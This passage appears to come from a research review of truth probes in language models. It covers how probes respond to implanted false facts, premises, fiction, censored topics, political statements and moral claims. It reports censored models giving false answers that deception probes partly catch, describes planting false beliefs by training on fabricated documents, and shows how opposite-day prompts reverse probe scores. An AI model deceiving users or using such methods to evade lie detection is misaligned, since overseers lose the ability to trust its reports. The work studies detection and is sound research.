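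The behavioral results fit the probe's scores only loosely. Open Character Training made the model slightly less likely to back down than emergent misalignment did, though it shifted the scores less than half as much. The misaligned model also defended false claims about ordinary facts at high rates, although their scores had barely changed. It may have stopped backing down on any claim, whatever it believed. Scores tracked behavior more closely for individual statements in the role-play models. Among claims believed in the relevant era, these models stood by about 7% of those scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above.

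### Why some falsehoods lose less

Playing a character consistently lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, but less for era-believed statements than for era-false ones. At layer 56 of Llama-3.3-70B, this difference was 0.86 on the raw scale with a system prompt and 0.93 with role-play training. With a system prompt, the difference appeared for all 15 characters.

This looks as if the probe partly follows the character's beliefs, but other results make this less clear. At layer 30, a system prompt lowered the probe's scores by 0.91 for era-believed statements and 1.88 for era-false ones, but also by 1.61 for era-true statements, which the character would have accepted too. Layer 30 may be a poor layer for this test, because when Sturgeon and colleagues put known facts into chat format, the probe fell to chance between layers 24 and 30 but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56.

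Much of the effect also appears without the right character. Sturgeon and colleagues sometimes gave the model 32 biographical facts instead of the person's name, which produced a difference of 0.88 at layer 30. Facts about a mixture of the other characters produced 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts produced about 0.35. On a smaller Qwen model, only the right character's facts had a positive effect. So on Llama, a historical setting may be enough to raise the relative scores of old beliefs, whichever character the model is playing.

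Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track plausibility or likelihood instead of belief. Era-believed statements are plausible falsehoods by design, and a mention of the aether is more likely in a conversation with Darwin than in one about a phone. The team trained a separate probe to tell era-believed statements from era-false ones, and its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). This is slight evidence against that possibility, but two probes with a low ordinary cosine can still give similar scores.

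Von Klinski and colleagues also tested probes in a game that rewards wrong answers, so that the model gives a wrong answer far higher probability than the right one. The recall probe trained on bare statements still scored the right answers higher, with an AUROC of 0.982, so it was not measuring how likely the model was to produce an answer. But the questions were ones like whether 11 is a prime number, where the true answer is also the more plausible one to anybody who knows arithmetic, so a probe for general plausibility would have passed as well.

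### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can separate truth from a model's belief by making the model believe something false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama-3.3-70B, usually one at a time. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F or so. In their most successful method, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the false fact as established, then trained the model on them along with ordinary web text.

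The model then behaved much as if it believed the claim. It used the claim when writing code for a smart oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. It usually kept to the claim when a second model argued against it for four turns, and even when told in the prompt that its recent training had included something false.

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on the altered model's activations, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, and checked that it worked on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements. They then applied it to pairs of answers, one matching the implanted fact and one matching the real fact. They counted the implant as successful only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the real one as false. This happened most of the time for most of the implanted facts, but less often for the most outrageous ones, such as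 gravity following an inverse cube law.

The claim that cakes bake best at 450°F is false and, unlike the knuckle claim, not a common belief. Only the altered model treats it as true, and the probe labels it true as well. This is the right result for detecting lies, but the same probe used as a fact-checker would approve a false claim.

The probe does not measure how firmly the model holds a belief, though. Slocum and colleagues also tried to implant the facts with a system prompt alone, choosing the most convincing of 20 candidate prompts for each fact. This usually reversed the probe's classifications too, but the prompted models often gave up the claim when challenged. The probe may be responding to whatever the model currently treats as true, including claims it would abandon when challenged.

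The effect of these prompts seems to conflict with the finding that role-play hardly changes a probe's scores. One likely reason is that the prompts differ. If a prompt tells the model to speak as Darwin, the model can play the part without accepting Darwin's chemistry. Slocum and colleagues selected prompts for how well they persuaded the model that a particular claim was true. They also used an earlier layer and compared two answers to the same question. In such a comparison, a modest change in scores can reverse the classification.

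### Telling implanted facts from real ones

An implanted falsehood that an ordinary truth probe classifies as true can still be detectable in the model's activations. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and added 20 true and false topics that they had not implanted. They trained a linear probe on all but one of the topics and tested it on the remaining one. Unlike an ordinary truth probe, this one was trained on implanted falsehoods labeled "false", so it could use any feature that distinguished them.

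| Type of false fact | Example | Does the ordinary probe usually accept it? | Does the specially trained probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Yes | No |
| Plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes | Mostly |
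| Conflict with basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Mostly |

Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding from this difference that the model internally represents which facts are false, because the difference might come from the training documents. Those documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and part of what the probe detected was how normal a statement seemed. The implanted true facts were meant to rule out a probe that only recognizes artificial documents, but they cannot rule out every such cue.

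### The same claims in differently trained models

Slocum and colleagues fitted their probe to the altered model, so in principle the implant could have affected the probe as well as the statements. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, avoided this by fitting a recall probe to the original Qwen3-32B and leaving the probe unchanged. They trained it on statements about cities and Spanish words, along with the negations of those statements.

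Four versions of the model were trained on documents about the same everyday uses of AI. Each version's documents gave a different main motive for most users: helping others, exploiting others, getting ahead by legitimate means, or just finishing the task. Each version came to endorse the account in its own documents, and the probe scored that account as more true than the other three.

Every version received the same claims, so neither the truth of the claims nor their popularity can explain why the scores differed between versions. The difference must come from what each model had learned. This is stronger evidence than the cake example that a probe trained on simple facts can track a model's beliefs, although these beliefs are about AI users, not the model itself.

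The probe may have detected familiarity rather than belief, since each version had been trained on its own account thousands of times. Kumar and colleagues therefore also scored the negated claims, and the result held. A probe that detected only familiar wording should have given a claim and its negation similar scores, because they share nearly all their words. It is harder to rule out that the probe detected likelihood. Training on documents that say most users want to exploit people makes the model assign that sentence a higher probability and its negation a lower one. Coming to believe the sentence would be expected to have the same effect.

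## Counterfactual premises, fiction and unknown entities

Training on false documents can change what a model treats as true, and a sentence in the prompt may have a similar effect. For example, a prompt might read "Suppose Paris is in Italy. The Eiffel Tower is in Italy." The second sentence is false, but it follows from the first because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A truth probe should give it a low score if we want the probe to detect what is actually true, and a high score if we want it to detect what is true under the prompt's premise.

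### Three readings of one sentence

A statement is true in the actual world if it describes things as they are. It is true given a premise if it would hold were the premise true. It is true within a story if it holds in the world of that story, even when the prompt contains none of the story's text. These readings predict different scores:

| Reading | "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy", after "Suppose Paris is in Italy" | "Peter Pan can fly", with nothing before it |
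|---|---|---|
| Actual world | Low | Low, or no score, since Peter Pan does not exist |
| Given a premise | High | No premise to apply |
| Within a story | High if the two sentences open a story | High |

Anyone using a probe needs to know whether it measures truth given the preceding text or truth in the actual world. If a company uses the first kind to check answers that a model bases on web pages, a false claim on a page will raise the score of every answer that follows from it. A probe that measures truth in the actual world, when used as a lie detector, will wrongly flag a model that is only working through a thought experiment.

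*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three beliefs that a score might reflect. A prior belief ignores the premise, a conditional belief assumes the premise is true, and a marginal belief weighs the premise by how likely it is to be true. In the Paris example, only a conditional belief would produce a high score, because a model with good reason to think that Paris is in France would give the premise little weight. A perfectly consistent reasoner's marginal belief would equal its prior belief, but a model's may differ because the model may not use a fact until the text mentions it.

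### Supporting, contradicting and irrelevant context

Schouten and colleagues tested which of these beliefs a probe's score resembles. Each of their inputs contains one or more premises followed by a hypothesis, each described as "correct" or "incorrect". One dataset uses school science questions, such as whether New York's shortest days fall in December or June. A premise might be that December is in winter in New York, and the hypothesis might be that the answer is "June". The other dataset uses descriptions of pictures that the model cannot see. If the premise "Four children are playing in some water" describes a picture correctly, so does the hypothesis "The children are wet".

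They trained some probes on hypotheses alone, much like recall probes, and others on hypotheses that followed an affirmed premise. The models were two sizes of Llama-2 and two versions of OLMo-7B, an open model. If *p*(*h*) is the score without a premise and *p*(*h*; *q*⁺) the score after an affirmed one, the premise effect is

PE = *p*(*h*; *q*⁺) − *p*(*h*).

They then calculated four error scores, each as a multiple of this effect:

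| Score | What it compares with the premise effect | What a score of 0 means |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The size of the change after a premise made of random characters | Gibberish has no effect |
| E2 | The size of the change after an unrelated premise | Irrelevant sentences have no effect |
| E3 | The change after a denied premise, counted only if it goes the same way as the change after an affirmed one | The scores fit a conditional belief |
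| E4 | The size of the gap between the scores after affirmed and denied premises | The scores fit a marginal belief |

Suppose a hypothesis scores 0.5 alone, 0.9 after an affirmed premise, 0.6 after a denied one and 0.7 after gibberish. The premise effect is 0.4, so E1 is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, E3 is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and E4 is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. E3 and E4 always add up to at least 1, because a score cannot fit both kinds of belief at once if the premise has any effect.

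Here are the average scores for logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B, each at its most accurate layer:

| Dataset and training | Hypothesis follows: premise affirmed / denied | Hypothesis contradicted: premise affirmed / denied | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, hypotheses alone | 0.78 / 0.59 | 0.24 / 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Science, with premises | 0.92 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
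| Pictures, hypotheses alone | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.32 / 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| Pictures, with premises | 0.93 / 0.77 | 0.06 / 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Schouten and colleagues found that premises affected the scores of even the probes trained on hypotheses alone. They found no layer where a probe was unaffected by the premise and still did better than chance. Training a probe on isolated statements therefore does not guarantee that its scores measure truth in the actual world.

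On the science questions, the scores were closer to a conditional belief than to a marginal one. Denying a true premise lowered the right answer's average score from 0.78 to 0.59. The score may have stayed above 0.5 because the model's stored knowledge of the answer still affected it. But a conditional belief could also stay above 0.5, since denying a premise often removes one reason for a conclusion without refuting it. The Paris example is a stricter test because its premise implies a false conclusion.

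In the third row of the table, "The children are wet" and similar hypotheses unexpectedly scored higher when the supporting description was presented as incorrect rather than correct. The wording of a hypothesis in this dataset partly predicts its label, and Schouten and colleagues think that logistic regression learned this pattern. The probe was 85% accurate after affirmed premises, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

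The high values of E1 and E2 are a more general problem. For probes trained on hypotheses alone, a string of random characters typically changed the score about as much as a relevant premise did. Moving to the 13-billion-parameter model did not consistently reduce the errors, but training with premises roughly halved them. Part of that reduction arises because the errors are divided by the probe's response to relevant premises, which is smaller for probes trained on hypotheses alone. E1 and E2 also ignore the direction of each change, so high values show that the probe's scores are unstable but don't show that random characters make statements look true.

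An unrelated sentence may have an effect because true statements tend to appear together in training text, as in the toy model of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. This would not explain why gibberish, which is neither true nor false, also has an effect.

Chat training may also affect which belief a probe detects. Probe scores depended more on whether the text affirmed or denied a premise in the later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo model than in the base model. Schouten and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, which would make sense if the model learns to work with what its user tells it.

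### Changing the premise inside the model

Schouten and colleagues tested whether changing the premise's position along the truth direction affects the hypothesis's position. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they shifted the activations at the word "correct" or "incorrect" in the premise, and at the period after it, along the truth direction. They then measured where the hypothesis fell along the same direction.

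Moving the activations of affirmed premises toward "false" lowered the scores of hypotheses that followed from them and raised the scores of hypotheses that contradicted them. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points. These opposite changes suggest that the model uses something along this direction when it computes what a premise implies, because if the altered activations had only leaked into the later sentence, both kinds of hypothesis should have moved the same way. The effect was modest, so the model may also use other routes. Directions from logistic regression had less effect than those from a difference of means.

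Marks and Tegmark's intervention changed whether a model called a statement true. Here, the change also affected a second statement because it was logically related to the first.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

Schouten and colleagues trained their probes on the same kinds of questions they tested them on, but Bao and colleagues trained theirs on simple affirmative and negated facts, then tested them on tasks where the prompt supplies the relevant information. On Llama-3.1-8B, they used science questions and yes-no questions, each with a passage, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each true answer or summary had a false counterpart.

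The probes transferred to all three tasks and generally did better when the prompt listed the possible answers or included worked examples. This transfer may not show that recall probes detect whether an answer fits a given passage, because the passages were ordinary science and encyclopedia text, and the answers they support are usually true in the world as well. A model that had already learned the answer could represent it as true without using the passage.

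The news summaries are a better test because a model is less likely to remember the details of a particular article. But the true and false summaries came from different datasets, and the false ones were mostly machine-written summaries that annotators had marked as unfaithful, so the two groups may also differ in style. Bao and colleagues point out that following a false passage faithfully is acceptable if the standard is agreement with the text, but not if it is factual truth. Testing which standard their probes follow would require rewriting the passages to support false answers.

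### Longer contexts and conversations

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied passages that contradict what a model has learned. They instructed the model to support each statement in one prompt and refute it in another, then subtracted the activations just before the false answer from those just before the true one. They did this with and without a relevant passage and measured the angle between the two resulting vectors.

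In all four models, the angle between the vectors was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and smallest in the middle layers. In later layers it stayed about the same or grew, depending on the model and dataset. The angle was larger for passages that contradicted the model's knowledge than for passages that agreed with it. At the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradicting passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of random text did. Agreeing passages did not reliably turn it further than random text did.

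These vectors probably do not represent truth. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both of its vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged. The angle therefore measures how a passage changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it, regardless of which is correct. The results still suggest that a direction found without context may not fit activations that follow a long passage.

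In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on yes-no questions in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, using the activation at the "Yes" or "No". They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. After a few examples, the same probe scored false answers above true ones. As in the ally and rival game, the probe did not separate truth from the expected answer.

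Lampinen and colleagues fixed this by adding opposite-day questions to the training data, which forced the probe to separate truth from the requested answer. The new probe still reversed on some questions. In one role-played conversation, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the probe ranked false answers about the conversation's topics above true ones, while its scores for basic science questions were roughly unchanged. The conversation was someone else's script, which Lampinen and colleagues replayed as though Gemma had produced it.

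A science fiction story in the prompt, clearly presented as a story, had a much weaker effect. So a long text full of false claims is not enough to reverse the scores, and it seems to matter whether the model reads the claims as fiction or has apparently made them itself. The reversal is much larger than the small shifts Sturgeon and colleagues found after role-play training. One possible reason is that Lampinen and colleagues read the activation at a yes or no, and the conversation had already changed which answer to expect. Training on opposite-day prompts separates truth from one kind of expected answer but may not separate it from others.

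### When neither "true" nor "false" fits

All these tests assume that the model has some basis for judging a statement true or false. It has none for "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", because Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad invented both names for *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They count a statement as true for a model if what the model has learned supports it enough, false if what the model has learned supports its negation enough, and "neither" otherwise, whether or not the statement is actually true. A statement about a real but obscure city could therefore be "neither" for one model and true for another.

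An ordinary two-way probe cannot represent this third case. The formula σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) returns a number for any activation, and the probability of "false" is always one minus the probability of "true". A lack of support for the statement therefore counts as support for its negation. Even a score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the model may not represent the statement as either true or false, or the probe may fail to detect that it does.

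Ignoring scores near 0.5 filters out statements about unknown things only if those statements score near 0.5. The probe was not trained on such statements, so nothing keeps their scores in that range. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tried a version of this filter on three kinds of two-way probe and found that the probes often still classified invented statements as true or false with high confidence.

Their alternative uses three linear probes, which detect "true", "false" and "neither" separately, and a final step that converts their outputs into probabilities. "Neither" statements have their own direction, so they don't have to be placed between true and false. The probes also read every token instead of only the last. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" has no truth value until "Latvia", so training first finds the tokens that best distinguish the classes, then keeps only those in the part of the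 sentence that completes the claim.

Conformal prediction determines when the probe abstains. It returns a set of labels instead of a single one, using a cutoff set on labeled calibration data so that the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α, for a user-chosen α. With α = 0.1, a set containing only "true" is a confident verdict, a set containing "true" and "neither" indicates doubt, and an empty set means that the statement is unlike anything in the calibration data. The guarantee holds only for new statements that resemble the calibration data, which is a serious restriction for a probe meant to catch unfamiliar kinds of falsehood.

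Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The three-way probe was more accurate than the two-way ones and transferred better between subjects. A simpler three-way classifier, which read only the last token, was about as accurate as the three-way probe on statements like its training data but transferred less well. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the third label rather than the more elaborate training.

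The directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites, although a two-way probe assumes they are. Steering along the new "true" direction had a larger specific effect on correct continuations than steering along a difference of means (0.44 compared with 0.16 on a standardized scale). The detector from *Truth is universal* did almost as well, at 0.41, so a probe can find a direction that influences the model without abstaining.

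The third label is also confounded, because every "neither" statement in the training data contains invented words, while the true and false statements contain real ones. A probe that detected made-up names would score as well as one that detected missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for what a model does not know. A useful test would use real, pronounceable names too obscure for the model to have learned, with labels based on what each model can recall.

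A fair comparison between probes that can abstain and probes that can't should report both the share of statements each probe labels and its accuracy on them. A two-way probe has to label every statement true or false, so it gets some unknown ones right by luck. A probe that abstains on every difficult statement can look very accurate on the rest.

### Invented places and familiar fiction

Researchers disagree about how to label fiction. Ying and colleagues labeled "Peter Pan can fly" true and found that probes transferred well between fictional and factual statements. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) treats fictional statements as neither true nor false, because it concerns truth in the actual world. It labels "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" as "neither," even though the statement is correct within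 the cartoon.

They wanted to know how much a probe's boundary depends on such choices. They trained a linear probe to separate true statements from everything else, then relabeled one group of "neither" statements as true and trained it again. The measure is the share of real facts that the first probe accepted and the second rejects:

retraction rate = (facts accepted before but not after) / (facts accepted before).

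If the relabeled statements lie far from the real facts in activation space, the boundary must move to include them, and some facts may end up on the wrong side. In sixteen models, relabeling invented statements moved the boundary most. Statements from familiar fiction stayed more tightly grouped and moved it less.

A later version, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, covers 21 models and adds a test of the models' answers. The researchers put 100 of the "neither" statements in the prompt and asked whether a real fact was true, false or neither. The table gives median retraction rates in this test. Each range covers two versions of the invented or fictional statements.

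| Subject | Invented statements in the prompt | Fictional statements in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.51–0.53 | 0.17–0.27 |
| Word definitions | 0.49–0.67 | 0.29–0.34 |

For the retrained probes, the rates were below 0.02 on cities, 0.04 on medicines and 0.08 on word definitions. The order of invented and fictional statements was also less consistent with these probes, which weakens the conclusion of the first version.

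These results do not establish that the models' beliefs stay stable while their answers change. In the probe test, only the labels change, so the model processes each fact without the new assumption in its input. The low rates show that relabeling barely moves the boundary around real facts, but not what the activations would look like after 100 sentences about invented cities. Answering "neither" also counts as a retraction, and a model might answer that way because the prompt has made the question confusing.

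The facts that models gave up were often ambiguous. One is that Lima is in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio. Others involve rare words or borderline categories, such as whether a violin is a string.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, did put premises into the text that the probe reads. They used the three-way probe to find which statements a model accepts, rejects or suspends judgement on. For each accepted statement *P*, they combined it with every other statement *x* that the model does not reject, in the form "Given *x*, *P*", and calculated

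stability of *P* = share of statements *x* for which the probe's probability of "true" stays above a threshold.

The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the model accepts. Across 12 models, average stability was typically 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medicines. A statement's probe score alone explained less than half of the variation. Among statements with similar scores, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenges in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The stability measure therefore captures something about a model's behavior that a single score does not.

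"Given *x*, *P*" has yet another meaning here, however, because the probe's training labels follow a three-valued logic in which a conditional with a false premise is neither true nor false. "Given that Paris is in Italy, the Eiffel Tower is in Italy" would therefore be labeled "neither", although the conclusion follows from the premise. If the premise is true, the conditional takes the truth value of *P*, even if the two are unrelated. A high score from this probe means that the model still supports a claim when another claim is mentioned, not that the claim would be true if the other one were.

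## Politically contested facts and value judgements

Some statements are hard to test a probe on because people disagree about them, even though their meaning is clear. "The Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989" is a factual claim with a clear answer, but China censors discussion of it. "Mocking a crying child is wrong" is a moral claim that almost everyone accepts. "The law should protect the right to own a gun" is a value claim that people disagree about.

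A researcher can label the claim about Beijing and check whether a probe's score matches the facts or a political line. A high score for the claim about the child is harder to interpret, because the claim is certainly popular and may also be true, and the score could reflect either. The claim about guns has no label that everyone would accept.

### Censored facts

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or deny certain facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two such models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Both often give false answers about topics like the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, but occasionally give correct ones, so they have evidently learned at least some of the facts. The answers they are trained to give therefore conflict with facts they have learned, and researchers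 did not have to create this conflict themselves. Hollinsworth and colleagues also use censored topics to test their deception probes.

Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 test questions on 12 topics. They collected over 1,500 relevant facts from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, and had a Google model check them. They then tested several ways to distinguish the Qwen models' truthful answers from untruthful ones.

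One method was a linear probe trained on 306 pairs of examples. In each pair, the same sentence, such as "The world's largest mammal is the blue whale", appears once after an instruction to give accurate information and once after an instruction to give false information. The labels depend on the instruction, so this is a deception probe rather than a recall probe. The table gives the balanced accuracy of each method on the censored topics.

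| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The censored model judges the answer as if another model had written it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The censored model says whether its own last answer was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

A probe that followed the answers the developers trained the model to give would have scored the censored falsehoods as honest. The probe did better than that on both models, and on the smaller one it nearly matched the model's own verdict. It also avoided the reversal in the third row, where the smaller model reported inaccuracy more often after truthful answers (51.6%) than after untruthful ones (20.5%).

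On the smaller model, the probe flagged 68.7% of untruthful answers and 3.2% of truthful ones. On Qwen3-32B, it flagged 85.7% of untruthful answers but also 43.0% of truthful ones, although Casademunt and colleagues had set the cutoff so that it flagged only 1% of ordinary chat responses. A sensitive topic may be enough to raise the probe's score, even when the answer is truthful.

It is also unclear how much the probe responds to falsehood rather than evasion. An answer counted as untruthful if it had a low accuracy rating and mentioned no more than half of the relevant facts, regardless of how many it contradicted. A vague answer with no false claims could therefore count as untruthful.

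The same probes did poorly on TruthfulQA, with AUROCs of 0.606 and 0.527. This may be because a deception probe shouldn't be expected to flag misconceptions the model didn't produce. The researchers supplied the false answers to the TruthfulQA questions, whereas the Qwen models generated the censored answers themselves. But the probes also had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on ten practice questions about the censored topics, which is hard to reconcile with their results on the other 90. Casademunt and colleagues had used the practice questions, along with TruthfulQA and a role-playing dataset, to choose the layer and the wording of the instructions.

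### Political leaning and accuracy

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a recall probe more directly on political facts. They used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for accuracy and another for political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated, so a method that detects accuracy should do no better than chance at detecting leaning.

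Their recall probe learned only from Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" sentences. To apply it to a political statement, they asked the base version of Llama-3.1-8B whether the statement was factually correct, then added "True" to one copy of the prompt and "False" to another. If *h*_T and *h*_F are the activations at those two words, and *m*_T and *m*_F are their averages over the training prompts, then

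score = *w*·(*h*_T − *m*_T) − *w*·(*h*_F − *m*_F).

Subtracting the averages is meant to remove the effect of the words themselves but keep the effect of whether they are correct. Canavan and colleagues also tested the method of Burns and colleagues, other probes trained without truth labels, and several ways of prompting the model.

When the model was asked whether the statement was left-wing, every method's output matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels, as it should. When the model was asked about accuracy, nearly every method still matched the leaning labels better, including the number-comparison probe, whose training data contained no politics. The only exceptions were ensembles that combined many probes, each pointing along a principal component of the activations.

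Canavan and colleagues suggest that political leaning is more salient in the model than accuracy. This could affect a probe trained without any political statements. Suppose accuracy changes an activation by 1 unit in one direction, and political leaning changes it by 10 units in another. If the probe gives accuracy a weight of 1 and leaning a weight of only 0.2, leaning still changes its score by 2, while accuracy changes it by 1. The same probe would look excellent on sentences about numbers, because leaning doesn't vary there.

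Another possible explanation is that a model with 8 billion parameters hasn't learned whether many PolitiFact statements are accurate, because they are politicians' claims about particular votes or statistics. If the activations contain little information about accuracy, almost anything else could affect the score more than accuracy does.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found a political lean with a different method. They trained reward models (language models adapted to output a score) to rate true answers above false ones. The training data came from four datasets of mostly everyday and scientific facts, from which they removed the few explicitly political examples they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

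Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the gap usually grew with model size. The lean was strongest on labor unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and weaker or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Left-leaning statements might be more accurate on average about subjects like energy, but that seems less likely to explain the lean on labor unions. A simple model of three-word sequences showed a similar lean on only one of the four datasets, so style probably isn't the main cause. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open.

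Unlike training a reward model, training a probe doesn't change the language model, so a recall probe won't necessarily have the same political lean. The result still shows that labels for uncontroversial facts can produce a system with consistent political preferences, even when none of the labeled statements are political.

### What a high score on a value claim could mean

With political facts, a researcher can at least compare the probe's score with the answer. With value claims, it isn't obvious what the score should be. Here is what several kinds of probe would do with two of the earlier examples:

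| What the probe tracks | "Mocking a crying child is wrong" | "The law should protect the right to own a gun" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | High, if moral claims can be true | Depends on who is right, if anyone is |
| Wide approval of the claim | High | Middling |
| The model's endorsement of the claim | High for most models | Depends on the model |
| Approval of the thing described | Low, because mocking a child is bad | Depends on whose approval it is |
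| Pleasant tone | Low | Neutral or slightly high |

Some researchers have deliberately looked for a direction that measures approval. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) describes a "moral direction" in BERT, an early language model, and uses it to score actions from −1 to 1. The paper treats morality as the norms people actually hold, so a high score means that an action fits those norms, not that the norms are correct.

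Models have political leanings, which can affect the claims they endorse. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews research finding that most leading models lean left on highly polarized topics. A probe that tracked endorsement would therefore tend to score liberal claims higher than conservative ones. A probe that tracked political leaning directly could do the same.

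Whether a model endorses a claim may also depend on who it thinks is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that tests of political bias partly measure agreement with the person the model takes to be running the test. It asks a model the same 587 questions with no introduction, with the asker introduced as "a progressive Democrat", and with the asker introduced as "a conservative Republican". Comparisons between a probe's scores and a model's endorsements should also vary the asker's stated identity, since a single neutral question may not reveal a stable view.

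### Whether moral claims can be true

The definition of success for the probe also depends on a dispute in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with the nature of moral claims.

Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. A realist would say, for example, that the many people who once accepted slavery were wrong. On this view, a perfect truth probe would give a true moral claim a high score even if most people rejected it. Relativists think a moral claim is true only relative to the standards of some culture or person. The probe's score would then be incomplete unless we specify whose standards it uses, and the right score might change with the speaker.

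Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims try to state facts, but think there are no such facts. They would therefore count a high probe score for "Mocking a crying child is wrong" as a mistake. Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes instead of describing facts. On the simplest version of this view, the claims are neither true nor false, so the probe should abstain or give a middling score. *From Knowledge to Conjectures* (2025) takes this position on subjective opinions such as "pizza is better than hot dogs", but extending it to moral claims about cruelty to children is a further step.

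Some expressivists call moral claims true, but mean little more than that they endorse them. On their view, a probe for moral truth would be nearly the same as a probe for the model's endorsement.

Realists can therefore count a high score as a success, while error theorists count it as a failure. Experiments on language models can't settle which view is right. They can show how a model represents people's moral claims, but people talk as if those claims were true or false whichever view is correct.

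A lie detector can avoid some of this problem. If a model praises a policy that it rejects in every other context, the praise is insincere whether or not there is a moral fact about the policy. To detect this insincerity, the probe needs to track what the model endorses.

### Maths solutions mixed with political statements

Canavan and colleagues tested a probe on statements that have no objective label. They mixed solutions to school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset with political value claims that are typically liberal or conservative. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite the political claims as answers to questions, keeping only content that could not be objectively marked as correct. One answer was that the law should treat the right to bear arms as part of personal liberty.

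A good method should score correct solutions very high, incorrect ones very low and political claims in between. This standard assumes that the political claims have no truth value, or at least none that the model could determine. A realist, who thinks the claims are true or false, could still accept the standard as a requirement that the model be uncertain about hard questions.

To measure success, Canavan and colleagues compare how much the scores vary within each group. If *G* stands for the maths scores, *P* for the political scores, and μ for a group's average, then

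relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

The denominator is the variance of all the scores together when the two groups have equal weight. Suppose half the maths solutions score 1 and half score −1, so their average is 0 and their variance is 1:

| Political scores | Relative confidence | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 1 | The method is uncertain about politics, as it should be |
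| Half 1 and half −1 | 0.5 | It is as confident about politics as about maths |
| All 2 | 0.33 | It has separated politics from maths |

Every method that used no labels, or only labels for easier tasks, had a relative confidence below 0.6 on Llama-3.1-70B. If the political and maths scores have the same average, this means that the variance of the political scores is more than two-thirds that of the maths scores. Some of these methods had AUROCs over 0.8 on the maths solutions, so ranking those well did not guarantee suitable uncertainty about politics.

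A companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds some detail on how the methods failed. The table combines this detail with the paper's results.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number-comparison probe | Trains on labeled "larger than" sentences | Relative confidence below 0.6 |
| Method of Burns and colleagues | Looks for consistent, confident scores without labels | Mostly separated maths from politics |
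| Ensemble of principal components | Gives more weight to components that work on number comparisons | Weaker ranking of maths solutions |
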